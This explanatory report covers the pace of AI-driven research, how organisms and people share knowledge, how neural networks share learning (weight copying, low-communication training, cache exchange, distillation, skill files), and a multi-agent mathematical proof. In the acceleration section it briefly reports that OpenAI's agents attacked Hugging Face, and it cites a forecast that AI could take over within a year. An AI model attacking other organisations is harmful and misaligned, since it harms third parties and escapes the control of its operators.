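METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computation, data or new methods would stop further progress at Anthropic over the following 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Diminishing returns could also slow research without stopping it. Progress speeds up if AI raises researchers' productivity faster than the problems get harder, and slows down if it doesn't. Suppose one doubling of efficiency takes six months and the next requires 50% more work. The second will take four and a half months if the first makes research twice as productive,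 but just over seven months if the first makes it only 25% more productive.

Research judgement is another limit. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer immediately, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was worthwhile. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Agents may therefore produce work faster than people can review it.

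Testing takes time as well. A METR evaluation of about 1,000 runs should take a day, but it usually takes one or two weeks because equipment fails and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. That is up to a third of the time between Anthropic's recent models. New tests also take a lot of specialist work to create. For 50 tasks of 32 hours each, having two people attempt every task would take 3,200 hours.

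Companies can also choose to go more slowly. On 12 September 2026, during METR's assessment, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. METR still put Anthropic's pace in October at about twice the earlier rate. The time OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and it grew faster after the company's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

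### Fast and slow forecasts

METR's findings led many forecasters to expect faster progress, mainly because progress had already accelerated more than they expected and METR had found no clear obstacle to further acceleration. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who projected from Anthropic's internal figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

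Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are treating the fastest scenario as the expected one. Small differences in the assumed acceleration, which is based on about a year of data from one company, produce very different dates.

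The slower forecasts are based on work inside the companies rather than test scores. Naam thinks AI is improving quickly but from a much lower level than the charts suggest. Some of the recent speed may also be temporary. Companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used only a small share of their computing power, but once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as their total computing power.

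The choice of starting point matters less than the rate of improvement. A 33-fold gap between test scores and real work is about five doublings. Closing it would take 20 months if the length of tasks that AI can complete in real research doubles every four months, but five years if it doubles once a year.

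## What did communication do for adaptation in living things?

Organisms adapt faster when they can use what others have already found. Genes move between lineages through sex and, in bacteria, through direct transfer. Animals copy one another's behaviour, and people also pass on knowledge through language. But copying makes individuals more alike, which can slow the search for something better.

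### Genes from other lineages

Sex can bring together useful mutations that arose in different individuals. Suppose that in a population of a million, a tenth carries one useful mutation, another tenth carries a second, and nobody carries both. If individuals pair at random, 2% of pairings bring the two mutations together. In a species with one copy of each gene, about a quarter of the offspring from those pairings inherit both, provided the genes are not close neighbours on a chromosome. After one generation, about 5,000 individuals have both mutations.

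Without sex, the second mutation would have to arise again in a descendant of the first carrier, which could take thousands of generations in a population of this size.

Sex also breaks up combinations of genes that work well, and it rarely moves genes between species. Bacteria can acquire genes from much more distant relatives through plasmids, which are small rings of DNA. A cell with a plasmid can attach to a neighbour and give it a copy while keeping its own. The neighbour gets a working gene without having to evolve it, then passes it to its daughters and sometimes to other neighbours.

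Resistance to colistin, an antibiotic that doctors reserve for infections other drugs cannot treat, spread in this way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Emergence of plasmid-mediated colistin resistance mechanism MCR-1*, reported a resistance gene on a plasmid in *E. coli* from China. Between 2011 and 2014 they found it in 21% of 804 farm animals, 15% of 523 samples of raw meat and 1% of 1,322 samples from hospital patients with infections. Wang, van Dorp and colleagues (2018), in *The global distribution and spread of the mobilized colistin resistance gene mcr-1*, analysed 457 bacterial samples with the gene, from 31 countries. They traced every copy to a single event in the mid-2000s, when a mobile piece of DNA picked up the gene. Within about a decade, many unrelated strains on five continents had acquired it. Farmers also contributed to the spread by giving colistin to livestock,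 which favoured any strain that received the gene.

### When copying pays

An animal that copies a skill avoids the time and danger of discovering it. A young rat that eats what older rats eat doesn't have to test every food for poison. But copied behaviour may be out of date, and the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 that this can entirely cancel the benefit to the population.

Suppose the right way of finding food brings in ten meals, working it out alone uses up three, and copying uses up none. In each generation there is a 10% chance that the environment changes and the old method stops working. An individual that works out the method alone always ends up with seven meals. The first copier averages nine, because the copied method still works nine times out of ten.

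Copiers therefore multiply, but they increasingly copy other copiers, whose methods may be several generations old. Once copiers make up about 74% of the population, their average has fallen to seven meals and they no longer have an advantage. The whole population then averages seven meals, the same as if nobody copied, a result known as Rogers's paradox.

The paradox disappears if individuals copy more carefully. If everyone copies first, checks the result and works out a new method only when the copied one fails, the average rises to 9.7 meals, assuming checking itself loses them no meals. Copying also raises the average if learners can improve on what they copy, because they then reach methods that nobody could work out alone in one lifetime.

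Watching may also not be enough for a learner to tell how a skill works. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* describes an experiment in which some players saw exactly which resources another player had combined to make an item, while others had to infer part of the recipe. Players with the full recipe could easily reproduce the item, and this difference strongly affected how much knowledge the groups accumulated.

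### The collective brain

Cumulative culture is knowledge that grows over generations because learners build on what others pass on. A community can therefore know more than any one of its members. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* gives the example of the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers in the Congo, who use 32 medicinal plants, though no individual in the study knew all of them. Gorillas use nine of the same plants, and chimpanzees use six.

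Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that inventions come mainly from many people exchanging and combining ideas, and much less from exceptional individuals. On this hypothesis, a society innovates faster if more people are in contact, if they learn from one another accurately, and if their ideas differ. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, add that large populations have more inventors and are less likely to lose a skill by chance, and that better technology in turn supports a larger population.

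Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, had already put part of this idea into a mathematical model. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners fall short, typically by an amount α. Their results also vary, by an amount that depends on β, so a few lucky learners surpass the person they copied. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. If there are *N* learners, average skill changes in each generation by

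Δ*z* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill improves only if *N* is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577). The ratio α/β is high for skills that are hard to copy and that most learners get wrong in similar ways.

| α/β | Learners needed to keep the skill from declining |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 80 |
| 7 | about 620 |
| 9 | about 4,550 |

In this model, better copying can make up for a much smaller population. For the hardest skill in the table, reducing the typical copying loss by 22% has the same effect as having seven times as many learners.

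### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich developed the model to explain the archaeology of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

The Tasmanians' ancestors had also made bone tools. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Henrich estimated that Tasmania's 4,000 people included about 800 potential learners of a given skill. By his formula, 800 learners are enough to sustain a skill with a ratio of 7 but far too few for one with a ratio of 9.

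Some archaeologists had argued that the Tasmanians gave up tools of little use in their climate. Henrich replied that the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lived in a similar but colder climate and used bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. Their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools to make.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and its application to Tasmania. They say bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians went on to make woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which were harder, and they had many songs, dances and stories to learn. If a shrinking pool of learners had caused the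 loss, the harder skills should have been lost first.

The model also depends on whom people copy. When Vaesen simulated learners who copied only their parents, or only the most common behaviour, population size had no consistent effect on skill. Studies of small-scale societies often find that children learn mainly from their parents. Henrich had considered people who sometimes copy a parent and sometimes the most skilled person. In his model, this mixture slows any change in skill but leaves the critical population size the same. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether people regularly seek out the most skilled person to copy.

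Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as environmental risk. Only two found that larger populations had more complex technology, one covering 10 societies in Oceania and the other 45 small-scale food-producing societies. Neither study accounted for specialisation, which could produce the same pattern because people in larger societies can devote themselves to one craft. Defenders of the population-size explanation object that this count leaves out evidence linking larger populations to more complex languages and faster innovation. The Tasmanian record is too ambiguous to settle the matter, and experiments provide better evidence that contact helps people accumulate skills.

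### Too little connection and too much

Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues (2013), in *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, tested the effect of having more people to learn from. Participants learned to use image-editing software from either one or five members of the previous "generation", then passed on what they knew. Over ten generations, skill rose among those with five teachers but not among those with one. A second experiment began with experts at tying knots. Skill declined in both groups, but more slowly among those with five teachers.

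But more contact is not always better. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) had 144 students, in 24 groups of six, play a computer game about developing a remedy for a virus. Each player started with six ingredients and had 72 attempts to combine three ingredients at a time. Good combinations unlocked new ingredients along two separate paths, A and B. To get past the third level, a player had to combine the third ingredient from path A with the third from path B.

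In half the groups, every player saw the results of all five others after each attempt. The other groups were split into three pairs, and for the first 36 attempts players saw only their partner's results. After that, individual players took turns visiting another pair for three attempts before returning to their own.

| Third-level ingredients found | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
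|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| B | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Both | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

All seven groups that found both ingredients then combined them. The fully connected groups had higher scores early on because a useful discovery quickly reached everyone. But this also drew all six players onto the same path, and switching to the other would have lowered their scores for a while. On average, these groups stopped finding better remedies after only 35 attempts.

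Five of the partly connected groups failed despite their separation. In three of them, all the pairs had happened to take the same path, so they had nothing different to exchange. In the other two, the pairs started on different paths, but after the visits everyone switched to the path that was ahead.

The result depends on how the game works. Derex and Boyd designed it so that progress eventually required both paths, which favours groups that keep exploring both. They note that better-connected groups did better in an earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts. In that task, people searched a map for the most rewarding spot and could jump anywhere at any time, so an early choice did not limit later ones. Players in the remedy game could also copy new ingredients without error. In real life, a small isolated group may lose skills because people copy them badly, the danger in Henrich's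 model.

An intermediate amount of contact is therefore probably best. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) conclude in *Divide and conquer* that intermediate fragmentation leads to the most cultural accumulation. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes simulations in which full connection protected knowledge from loss but eliminated its diversity, while extreme fragmentation left groups so small that they lost knowledge. In the simulations of *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, skill rose suddenly once people had about five connections each, but the population then practised fewer different skills.

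### The speed of speech

Language lets people describe a method without demonstrating it, warn of dangers that are not present and explain why something works. But speech is slow, carrying about 39 bits per second on average, as Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) found in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*. They recorded 170 people reading short texts aloud in 17 languages and multiplied the syllables spoken per second by the average information in a syllable.

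A syllable that is easy to predict from the one before it carries little information. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019) explains that five bits correspond to a choice among 32 possible syllables, and eight bits to a choice among 256. Coupé and colleagues measured 4.8 bits per syllable in Basque and 8.0 in Vietnamese. Speakers of languages with less information per syllable tend to talk faster, so the overall information rates are similar, with a standard deviation of about five bits per second.

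At this rate, an hour of speech carries about 18 kilobytes. Reading out a human genome would take about five years without a break, while a dividing cell copies one in hours. But in Hledík and colleagues' human-like example, selection could add only 24 bits a year to the genome, an amount that would take less than a second to say. This comparison overstates the advantage of speech, because those 24 bits would be new information that had improved survival, whereas most conversation contains nothing new or useful. The 39 bits also measure how unpredictable the syllables are, which is a poor guide to how much a listener understands or remembers.

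Even a perfect explanation does not transfer a skill. A violin teacher can explain in a minute how to hold the bow, but the pupil will need years of practice, and so will the pupil's own students. Writing lets one explanation reach millions of people across centuries, but each reader still has to learn from it separately. People can copy a trained neural network's weights directly, so the copy does not have to repeat the learning.

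### Language as a major transition

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry (later a co-author of *Evolvable AI*) proposed that life became more complex through a few major transitions. In many of these, units that had reproduced separately came to reproduce as part of a larger whole, as when single cells became multicellular organisms. The transitions also changed how life stores and transmits information. Their list includes the genetic code, sexual reproduction and human language.

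Language gave people a second system of inheritance, alongside genes, that can carry an unlimited range of messages. Most animal signals concern the animal's immediate situation. People can talk about last winter, a distant valley or a tool that nobody has made yet, and they can combine a limited stock of words into sentences that no one has said before. Words are arbitrary symbols, so a language can add a new one for any new idea.

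*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) singles out the genetic code and language as the two hardest transitions. A code is useless without something to interpret it, and in both cases the code helps produce its own interpreter. DNA contains the instructions for the molecules that read DNA, and children learn much of their language by listening to people speak it. Prokopenko and colleagues argue that a workable code and its interpreter must therefore develop together, which makes such transitions rare. This is a conjecture, but it would help explain why no other species is known to have a language like ours.

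Rainey distinguishes changes in how information is passed on from the formation of new kinds of individuals. A beehive reproduces as a unit, and selection acts on whole hives. Language changed what people could inherit from one another, but human societies don't reproduce as hives do. A major transition in information can therefore speed up adaptation without merging individuals into a single organism. This distinction also matters for the claim that AI is the next major transition.

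## How do machines pass on what they have learned?

A trained neural network stores what it has learned as a list of numbers, which a computer can copy exactly. This is an advantage over people, who can't copy a teacher's brain into a pupil's head. But AI agents already in use mostly share what they find out by sending each other text, much as people do.

### Hinton's argument

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that thousands of copies of one model can each study different data. Each copy works out how its weights should change, and then all the copies apply the average of these changes, so every copy gains something from data that only one of them has seen. Hinton says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He thinks this advantage could make machines more intelligent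 than people.

Brains cannot share what they have learned by averaging their connections, because no two brains have the same neurons connected in the same way. A connection in a violin teacher's brain, for example, has no exact counterpart in the pupil's.

Hinton calls digital computation "immortal" because if one chip fails, the model can run on another. Manufacturers make digital chips so precisely that the same program gives the same results on any of them, but this precision takes a lot of energy. An analogue computer could use much less by letting the physical quirks of its circuits do part of the calculation. But learning would then fit the weights to one device's quirks, and those weights would work badly on any other device. When the device broke, its knowledge would be lost, so Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal". Brains are mortal in the same sense. A younger analogue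 computer could still learn from an older one by imitating its outputs, but Hinton calls such education "a slow and painful process".

In the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), Hinton concluded that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge. Companies already train large models using the copying and averaging he described. His conclusion is less certain, because it also depends on how much a system learns from each piece of data.

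### Five channels

The table lists the main ways of passing on learning, roughly in order of how much data they carry.

| What the sender passes on | What the receiver must share with the sender | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| All its weights | The same network design | Nothing from the sender, but the receiver's old weights go |
| Gradients, or changes to weights | The same design and nearly the same weights | The examples behind the changes |
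| Internal states (the numbers a model calculates while reading) | The same weights, or a trained translator between the two models | Anything the translator drops |
| Outputs for the receiver to imitate (distillation) | The ability to handle the same questions | Abilities that the chosen questions don't call on |
| Text, such as notes | A language, and the skill to follow what it says | Anything the writer can't put into words |

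Copied weights, shared gradients and distillation permanently change the model that receives them. Internal states and text help the model only while it has access to them, unless someone later trains it on them.

### Copying weights

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A fast data-centre link carrying 400 gigabits per second can send it in 40 seconds. A home connection would take about three days at 60 megabits per second, which Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives as a typical upload speed. Speech conveys an average of 39 bits per second, so sending the weights at that rate would take about 13,000 years.

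But the number of bits sent doesn't measure how much the receiver learns. A file of a trillion random numbers would take just as long to send, and the receiver would learn nothing from it, or from a second copy of the same model. The comparison with speech is also unfair, since nobody teaches by dictating the strengths of their neural connections. A nurse's two-second warning that a patient is allergic to penicillin contains about 80 bits and may save a life.

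A large amount of training data also does not guarantee a matching amount of knowledge. A person who listened to speech for eight hours a day, at 150 words a minute, would hear about two billion words in 80 years. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained on roughly 400 times as much text, about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its chat version still solved only 64% of a standard set of school maths problems. So although machines can share learning far faster than people, they also need far more examples to learn from.

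### Sharing gradients

A copied model replaces whatever the receiver had learned. To combine what several copies learn, developers average their gradients during training.

Suppose two copies both have a certain weight at 0.50. One copy calculates from its data that the weight should rise by 0.04, while the other calculates from its own data that it should fall by 0.02. The copies exchange these figures, and both raise the weight by the average, 0.01. In the simplest form of training, one machine that studied both sets of data would have made the same change. The copies repeat this for every weight at every step, so they stay identical.

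A gradient is useful only to a network with almost the same weights as the one that computed it. It is like the instruction "walk 100 metres north", which leads to the right place only from the right starting point. But a network that can use the gradient benefits from the sender's examples without processing them.

Averaging gradients at every training step means sending enormous amounts of data. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion weights that took about 235,000 steps to train. Over a 60-megabit-per-second connection, each exchange of gradients would take about eight days, so the whole run would take 5,000 years. This is why companies usually train large models in buildings full of closely connected chips.

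### Training that communicates rarely

Copies can also train on their own for a while and compare results later. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, works this way. All *M* copies start a round with the same weights, θ. Each trains on its own data for a number of steps, often hundreds, and ends up with slightly different weights, θₘ for copy *m*. The copies then calculate their average change,

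Δ = (1/*M*) Σ (θₘ − θ),

and use it to update θ for the next round. They could simply move to θ + Δ, which is the average of all the copies. It works much better to add momentum, which also carries the weights some way in the direction of earlier rounds, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper on a later version of the method.

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reported that eight copies trained in this way did as well as copies that synchronised at every step, with 500 times less communication. But the computers still stood idle during each exchange. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calculates that three clusters training a model with 100 billion weights would have to move 533 gigabytes per round. That takes over an hour at one gigabit per second, while a round of 500 one-second training steps takes about eight minutes.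 Their version compresses the changes and sends them during the next round of training.

In Decoupled DiLoCo, each copy of the model trains without waiting for the others. A central program collects whatever changes have arrived, merges them and sends back the new weights, one twenty-fourth of the model at a time. If some of the computers break down, the rest keep training.

Covenant-72B depended even more on compression, because its participants used ordinary internet connections. Anyone with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join, and at least 70 participants contributed. From every block of 4,096 weight changes, each participant sent only the 64 largest. Each of these took two bits for the size of the change and 12 for its position, or about 0.22 bits per weight in the block instead of the usual 32. The participants saved whatever they left out and added it to their changes in the next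 round. They also exchanged changes only once every 30 steps. Together with the compression, this made traffic about 4,400 times lower than with uncompressed exchange at every step. Communication took only 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of training.

The project also selected among contributions. A program tested samples of the proposed changes on a little data and gave priority to participants whose changes reduced the model's error. In a typical round, the project averaged changes from about 17 participants.

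| Method | Largest model | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo (2023) | 400 million weights | 500 times less communication |
| DiLoCoX (2025) | 107 billion | Training 357 times faster than with standard synchronisation over a 1-gigabit network |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Messages 146 times smaller, sent once every 30 steps |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion | About 240 times less bandwidth, in simulations |

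*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports using a new method to train a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States, over links of two to five gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronisation. In tests on real models, average accuracy was 64.1% with the new method and 64.4% with the standard one.

A large model may not be well trained. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes training a model with 100 billion weights over the open internet by splitting it among many computers instead of giving each a full copy. The run stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of what Covenant-72B received, and Cruz presents it as a test of viability. *Agora* (2026) describes a smaller model, Pluralis-8B, that was also split among computers on the internet.

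Covenant-72B is better evidence that training with little communication can produce a useful large model. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. But Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is far behind the leading models of 2026.

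### The cost of communicating less

Less communication usually means somewhat worse learning. *AutoLoCo* (2026) describes a method that chooses when to synchronise. The method used 73 exchanges, compared with DiLoCo's 100, and ended with a slightly lower error. Copies that synchronised at every step still had the lowest error.

Adding more copies also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI uses the results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) to estimate that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computation. If every further eightfold increase caused the same loss, 10,000 copies would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to reach the same quality. This is a long extrapolation, since nobody has trained anywhere near 10,000 copies.

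Results also vary with the setting. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) tested DiLoCo on models trained repeatedly on the same data. DiLoCo did better than simply averaging the copies but did not consistently beat ordinary training with the same number of steps. The researchers called it promising but not yet conclusive.

For now, access to chips limits training over the internet more than bandwidth does. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest such runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than the leading models. Covenant-72B, which finished later, used about 5 × 10²³ operations by the usual rule of thumb, which is still within the range Epoch AI gave. The scale of internet runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, but Epoch AI doubted that internet runs would catch up this decade. Large companies have little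 reason to train over the public internet, since they can build data centres, but they can use the same methods to connect distant data centres, as Google DeepMind did.

### Exchanging internal states

Two models can also share what they have calculated about a particular text, without changing any weights. As a language model reads, each of its layers calculates numbers for every token. The model stores these numbers in a key-value cache and reuses them as it writes, so it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. One model can send its cache to another instead of writing a message.

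Text is slow by comparison because the sender has to produce it one token at a time and the receiver has to process it from the beginning. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) points out that written language also contains a lot that serves fluency rather than the task.

In a model with Covenant-72B's design, the cache is about 150,000 times larger than the text it comes from. It holds about 164,000 numbers per token, or 2.6 million bits at two bytes per number, while identifying a token from a vocabulary of 262,208 takes 18 bits. A receiver with the same weights could calculate the same numbers from the text, so sending the cache instead of the text saves the receiver that computation but adds no information. Sending the cache instead of a short summary does add information, because the cache also reflects details that the summary leaves out.

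Two agents that run copies of the same model can exchange caches directly. *Agent Primitives* (2026) explains that the receiver attaches the sender's cache to its own instructions, adjusts the positions so that they form one sequence, and continues writing. The LatentMAS method does this without extra training. *KVMARK* (2026) reports that this method was consistently more accurate than exchanging text on tests of mathematics, common sense and programming.

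Different models represent text in different ways, so they need a translator (*See What I See, Know What I Think*, 2026). This is a small network that learns to turn one model's cache into numbers the other can use. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) designed one that compresses the sender's cache into a summary of what the receiver doesn't already have. Compared with text, it gave 23% more answers that exactly matched the correct one, and communication was 8.5 times faster. A score that gives credit for partly correct answers rose by 7.5%. When both models had the same text, a 13-megabyte version could be more accurate than an earlier translator of 956 megabytes. Rossi and colleagues describe these as early experiments.

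The receiver might score better without using the contents of the message, because an extra cache also changes its calculation in other ways. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) therefore proposes swapping the message for one that the sender produced for a different question. If accuracy stays the same, the content made no difference. The test also compares the sender's message with one that the receiver generates itself using the same amount of computation.

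*Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study in which exchanging internal states matched the accuracy of exchanging text but never exceeded it, so whether it improves accuracy is in dispute. Its advantage in speed is easier to explain, because the sender doesn't have to write anything out.

Sharing internal states also faces practical obstacles. *HyLaT* (2026) tests a method that combines text with internal states, but only on models with one and three billion weights. The method does not work with vLLM, a common program for running language models, and people cannot read the internal part of the exchange. Text is the only format that every model can handle, and *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) and *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (October 2026) both report that deployed systems of several agents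 coordinate only in natural language.

### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. If a sentence begins "She put the kettle on the", the teacher might give "stove" a probability of 60%, "hob" 25% and "Tuesday" almost nothing. A student that learns these probabilities gets more from the example than one that learns only that the next word was "stove". If the teacher's owner doesn't reveal the probabilities, the student can still train on text the teacher generates.

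Distillation can pass on learning where copying weights is impossible, because the student model can have a different design from the teacher and far fewer weights. Hinton expects mortal computers to depend on this kind of education.

The main drawback of this method is the time it takes to train the student. A computer network can deliver millions of the teacher's answers in minutes, but training the student on them can take days or weeks. The student learns only what the examples bring out. A teacher that can write Welsh will pass on little of it if every example is in English. The student may also pick up traits that nobody intended to pass on.

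### Notes and skill files

Text carries the least data but places the fewest requirements on the receiver. An agent might spend three hours discovering that a company's test server rejects dates in the American format. It can record this in one sentence, and any agent that reads the sentence can avoid the problem, whichever company made its model. A skill file is a longer note with instructions for a particular type of task, such as preparing an expenses report, and sometimes small programs. An agent loads the file when it needs it.

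The 400-gigabit link in the earlier example could send a 500-word skill file in less than a ten-millionth of a second, so bandwidth is hardly a limit. The delay comes from writing and reading the file. Reading it also takes up some of the limited text a model can handle at once, and the agent has to reread it for every new task.

A note can't turn a weak model into a strong one. Instructions for proving theorems, for example, don't help an agent that can't follow a proof. But agents can use notes without further training, and people can read and correct them. Useful skill files may spread much as useful techniques do in human culture, with agents adding improvements, though outdated or mistaken files can spread just as easily.

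### What stops copies from learning together

Averaging can fail when copies' weights have drifted too far apart. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by one weight and then multiply the result by another. It multiplies its input by four if both weights are 2, and also if both are −2. But averaging these two versions gives a network whose weights are both 0, so its output is always zero.

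If the copies stay close together, averaging does little harm. Weights of 1.6 and 2.5 multiply the input by four, just as weights of 2 and 2 do. Averaging the two pairs gives 1.8 and 2.25, which multiply it by 4.05. This is why the copies in DiLoCo start every round from the same weights. Too much compression can also make the copies drift apart, because each copy then applies only part of what the others have learned. Qi and colleagues warn that this makes the shared model learn less well.

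New learning can also overwrite old learning, so a lineage of models can lose abilities from one generation to the next. The same weights serve many purposes, and an update calculated only from legal documents can damage what a model knows about chemistry. Developers reduce the damage by mixing earlier material into later training. In the last stage of Covenant-72B's main training, about a quarter of the data was ordinary web text like that used earlier. Even so, the model became slightly worse at some simpler tasks while improving at harder ones.

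Many deployed models don't learn from use. In a podcast interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton describes copies that each absorb new data and then share what they have learned. *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* (roughly, "Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), an article in the Korean newspaper OhmyNews, objects that such descriptions give the public a false impression. Today's language models do nearly all their learning before release, and a chatbot that seems to remember a conversation is usually working from stored text.

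OhmyNews also makes two weaker objections. One is that one copy's data may push a weight up while another's pushes it down. Ordinary training handles such conflicts at every step by averaging the changes, as in the example of the weight at 0.50. The other is that copies on different hardware often don't calculate exactly the same results. But the tests of Decoupled DiLoCo included runs on two generations of Google's chips at once, and the models did as well as those trained on a single type of chip.

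The objection about frozen weights is a serious challenge to claims about speed. Companies can collect data from a model's use and train the next version on it, but somebody has to choose the data, run the training and test the result. Even at Anthropic's recent pace of about one new model every six weeks, a discovery that one copy makes at work would usually take weeks or months to reach the weights of the others, although sending those weights takes less than a minute. Until then, the discovery can reach the other copies only as text.

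## Do many connected agents improve faster than one?

Groups of AI agents that exchange text have solved problems that the same number of agents working separately could not. In other tests, exchanging messages made the answers worse. The result depends largely on whether the agents can check a finding before adopting it and have enough time to build on it.

### More attempts, shared work and shared findings

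A group can do better than one agent by making more attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 33 separate attempts have a 28% chance of solving it at least once. The agents don't need to communicate for this, but there must be a way to recognise the right answer at the end. Agents can also divide the work, so that one prepares the data while another writes the analysis. That saves time, but the agents have to agree on who does what and make the pieces fit together.

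Agents can also build on one another's findings, which can help far more than extra attempts when a problem has several steps. Suppose a solution takes three steps in order, and each agent gets one try at each step, with a 10% chance of success. One agent has a 0.1% chance of completing all three, and five separate agents have about a 0.5% chance that at least one of them will. If the five share every success, they can all move on when any one of them succeeds, so the chance of passing each step rises to 41% and the chance of solving the whole problem to about 7%. It would take about 71 separate agents to match that. This assumes that sharing takes no time or effort and that the agents always recognise a success.

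### The Navier–Stokes run

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a system of communicating agents had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had not known for about 90 years whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, if a smooth external force acts on the fluid.

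On 1 September, OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The agents worked in groups and could message others in their own group. On the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that fluid flow always stays smooth, while others tried to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents also worked for about 50 hours on a related question about fluids without viscosity, and solved it. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others.

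The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached its result about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output, or about one message per 48,000 tokens. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, which would make the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million.

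The Lean check is the strongest evidence that the proof is correct. Scientific American reported that it "all but guarantees" correctness, and OpenAI has published the Lean version, so others can repeat the check. People still have to confirm that the Lean version states the original problem properly. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* raised the question of whether a breakdown under an external force counts. OpenAI says it does, because the proof establishes one of the four statements in the official version of the problem. Outside mathematicians had not yet reviewed the proof when TechSpot covered the announcement, and Lo and Zhao still called the result a "proposed resolution" on 20 November.

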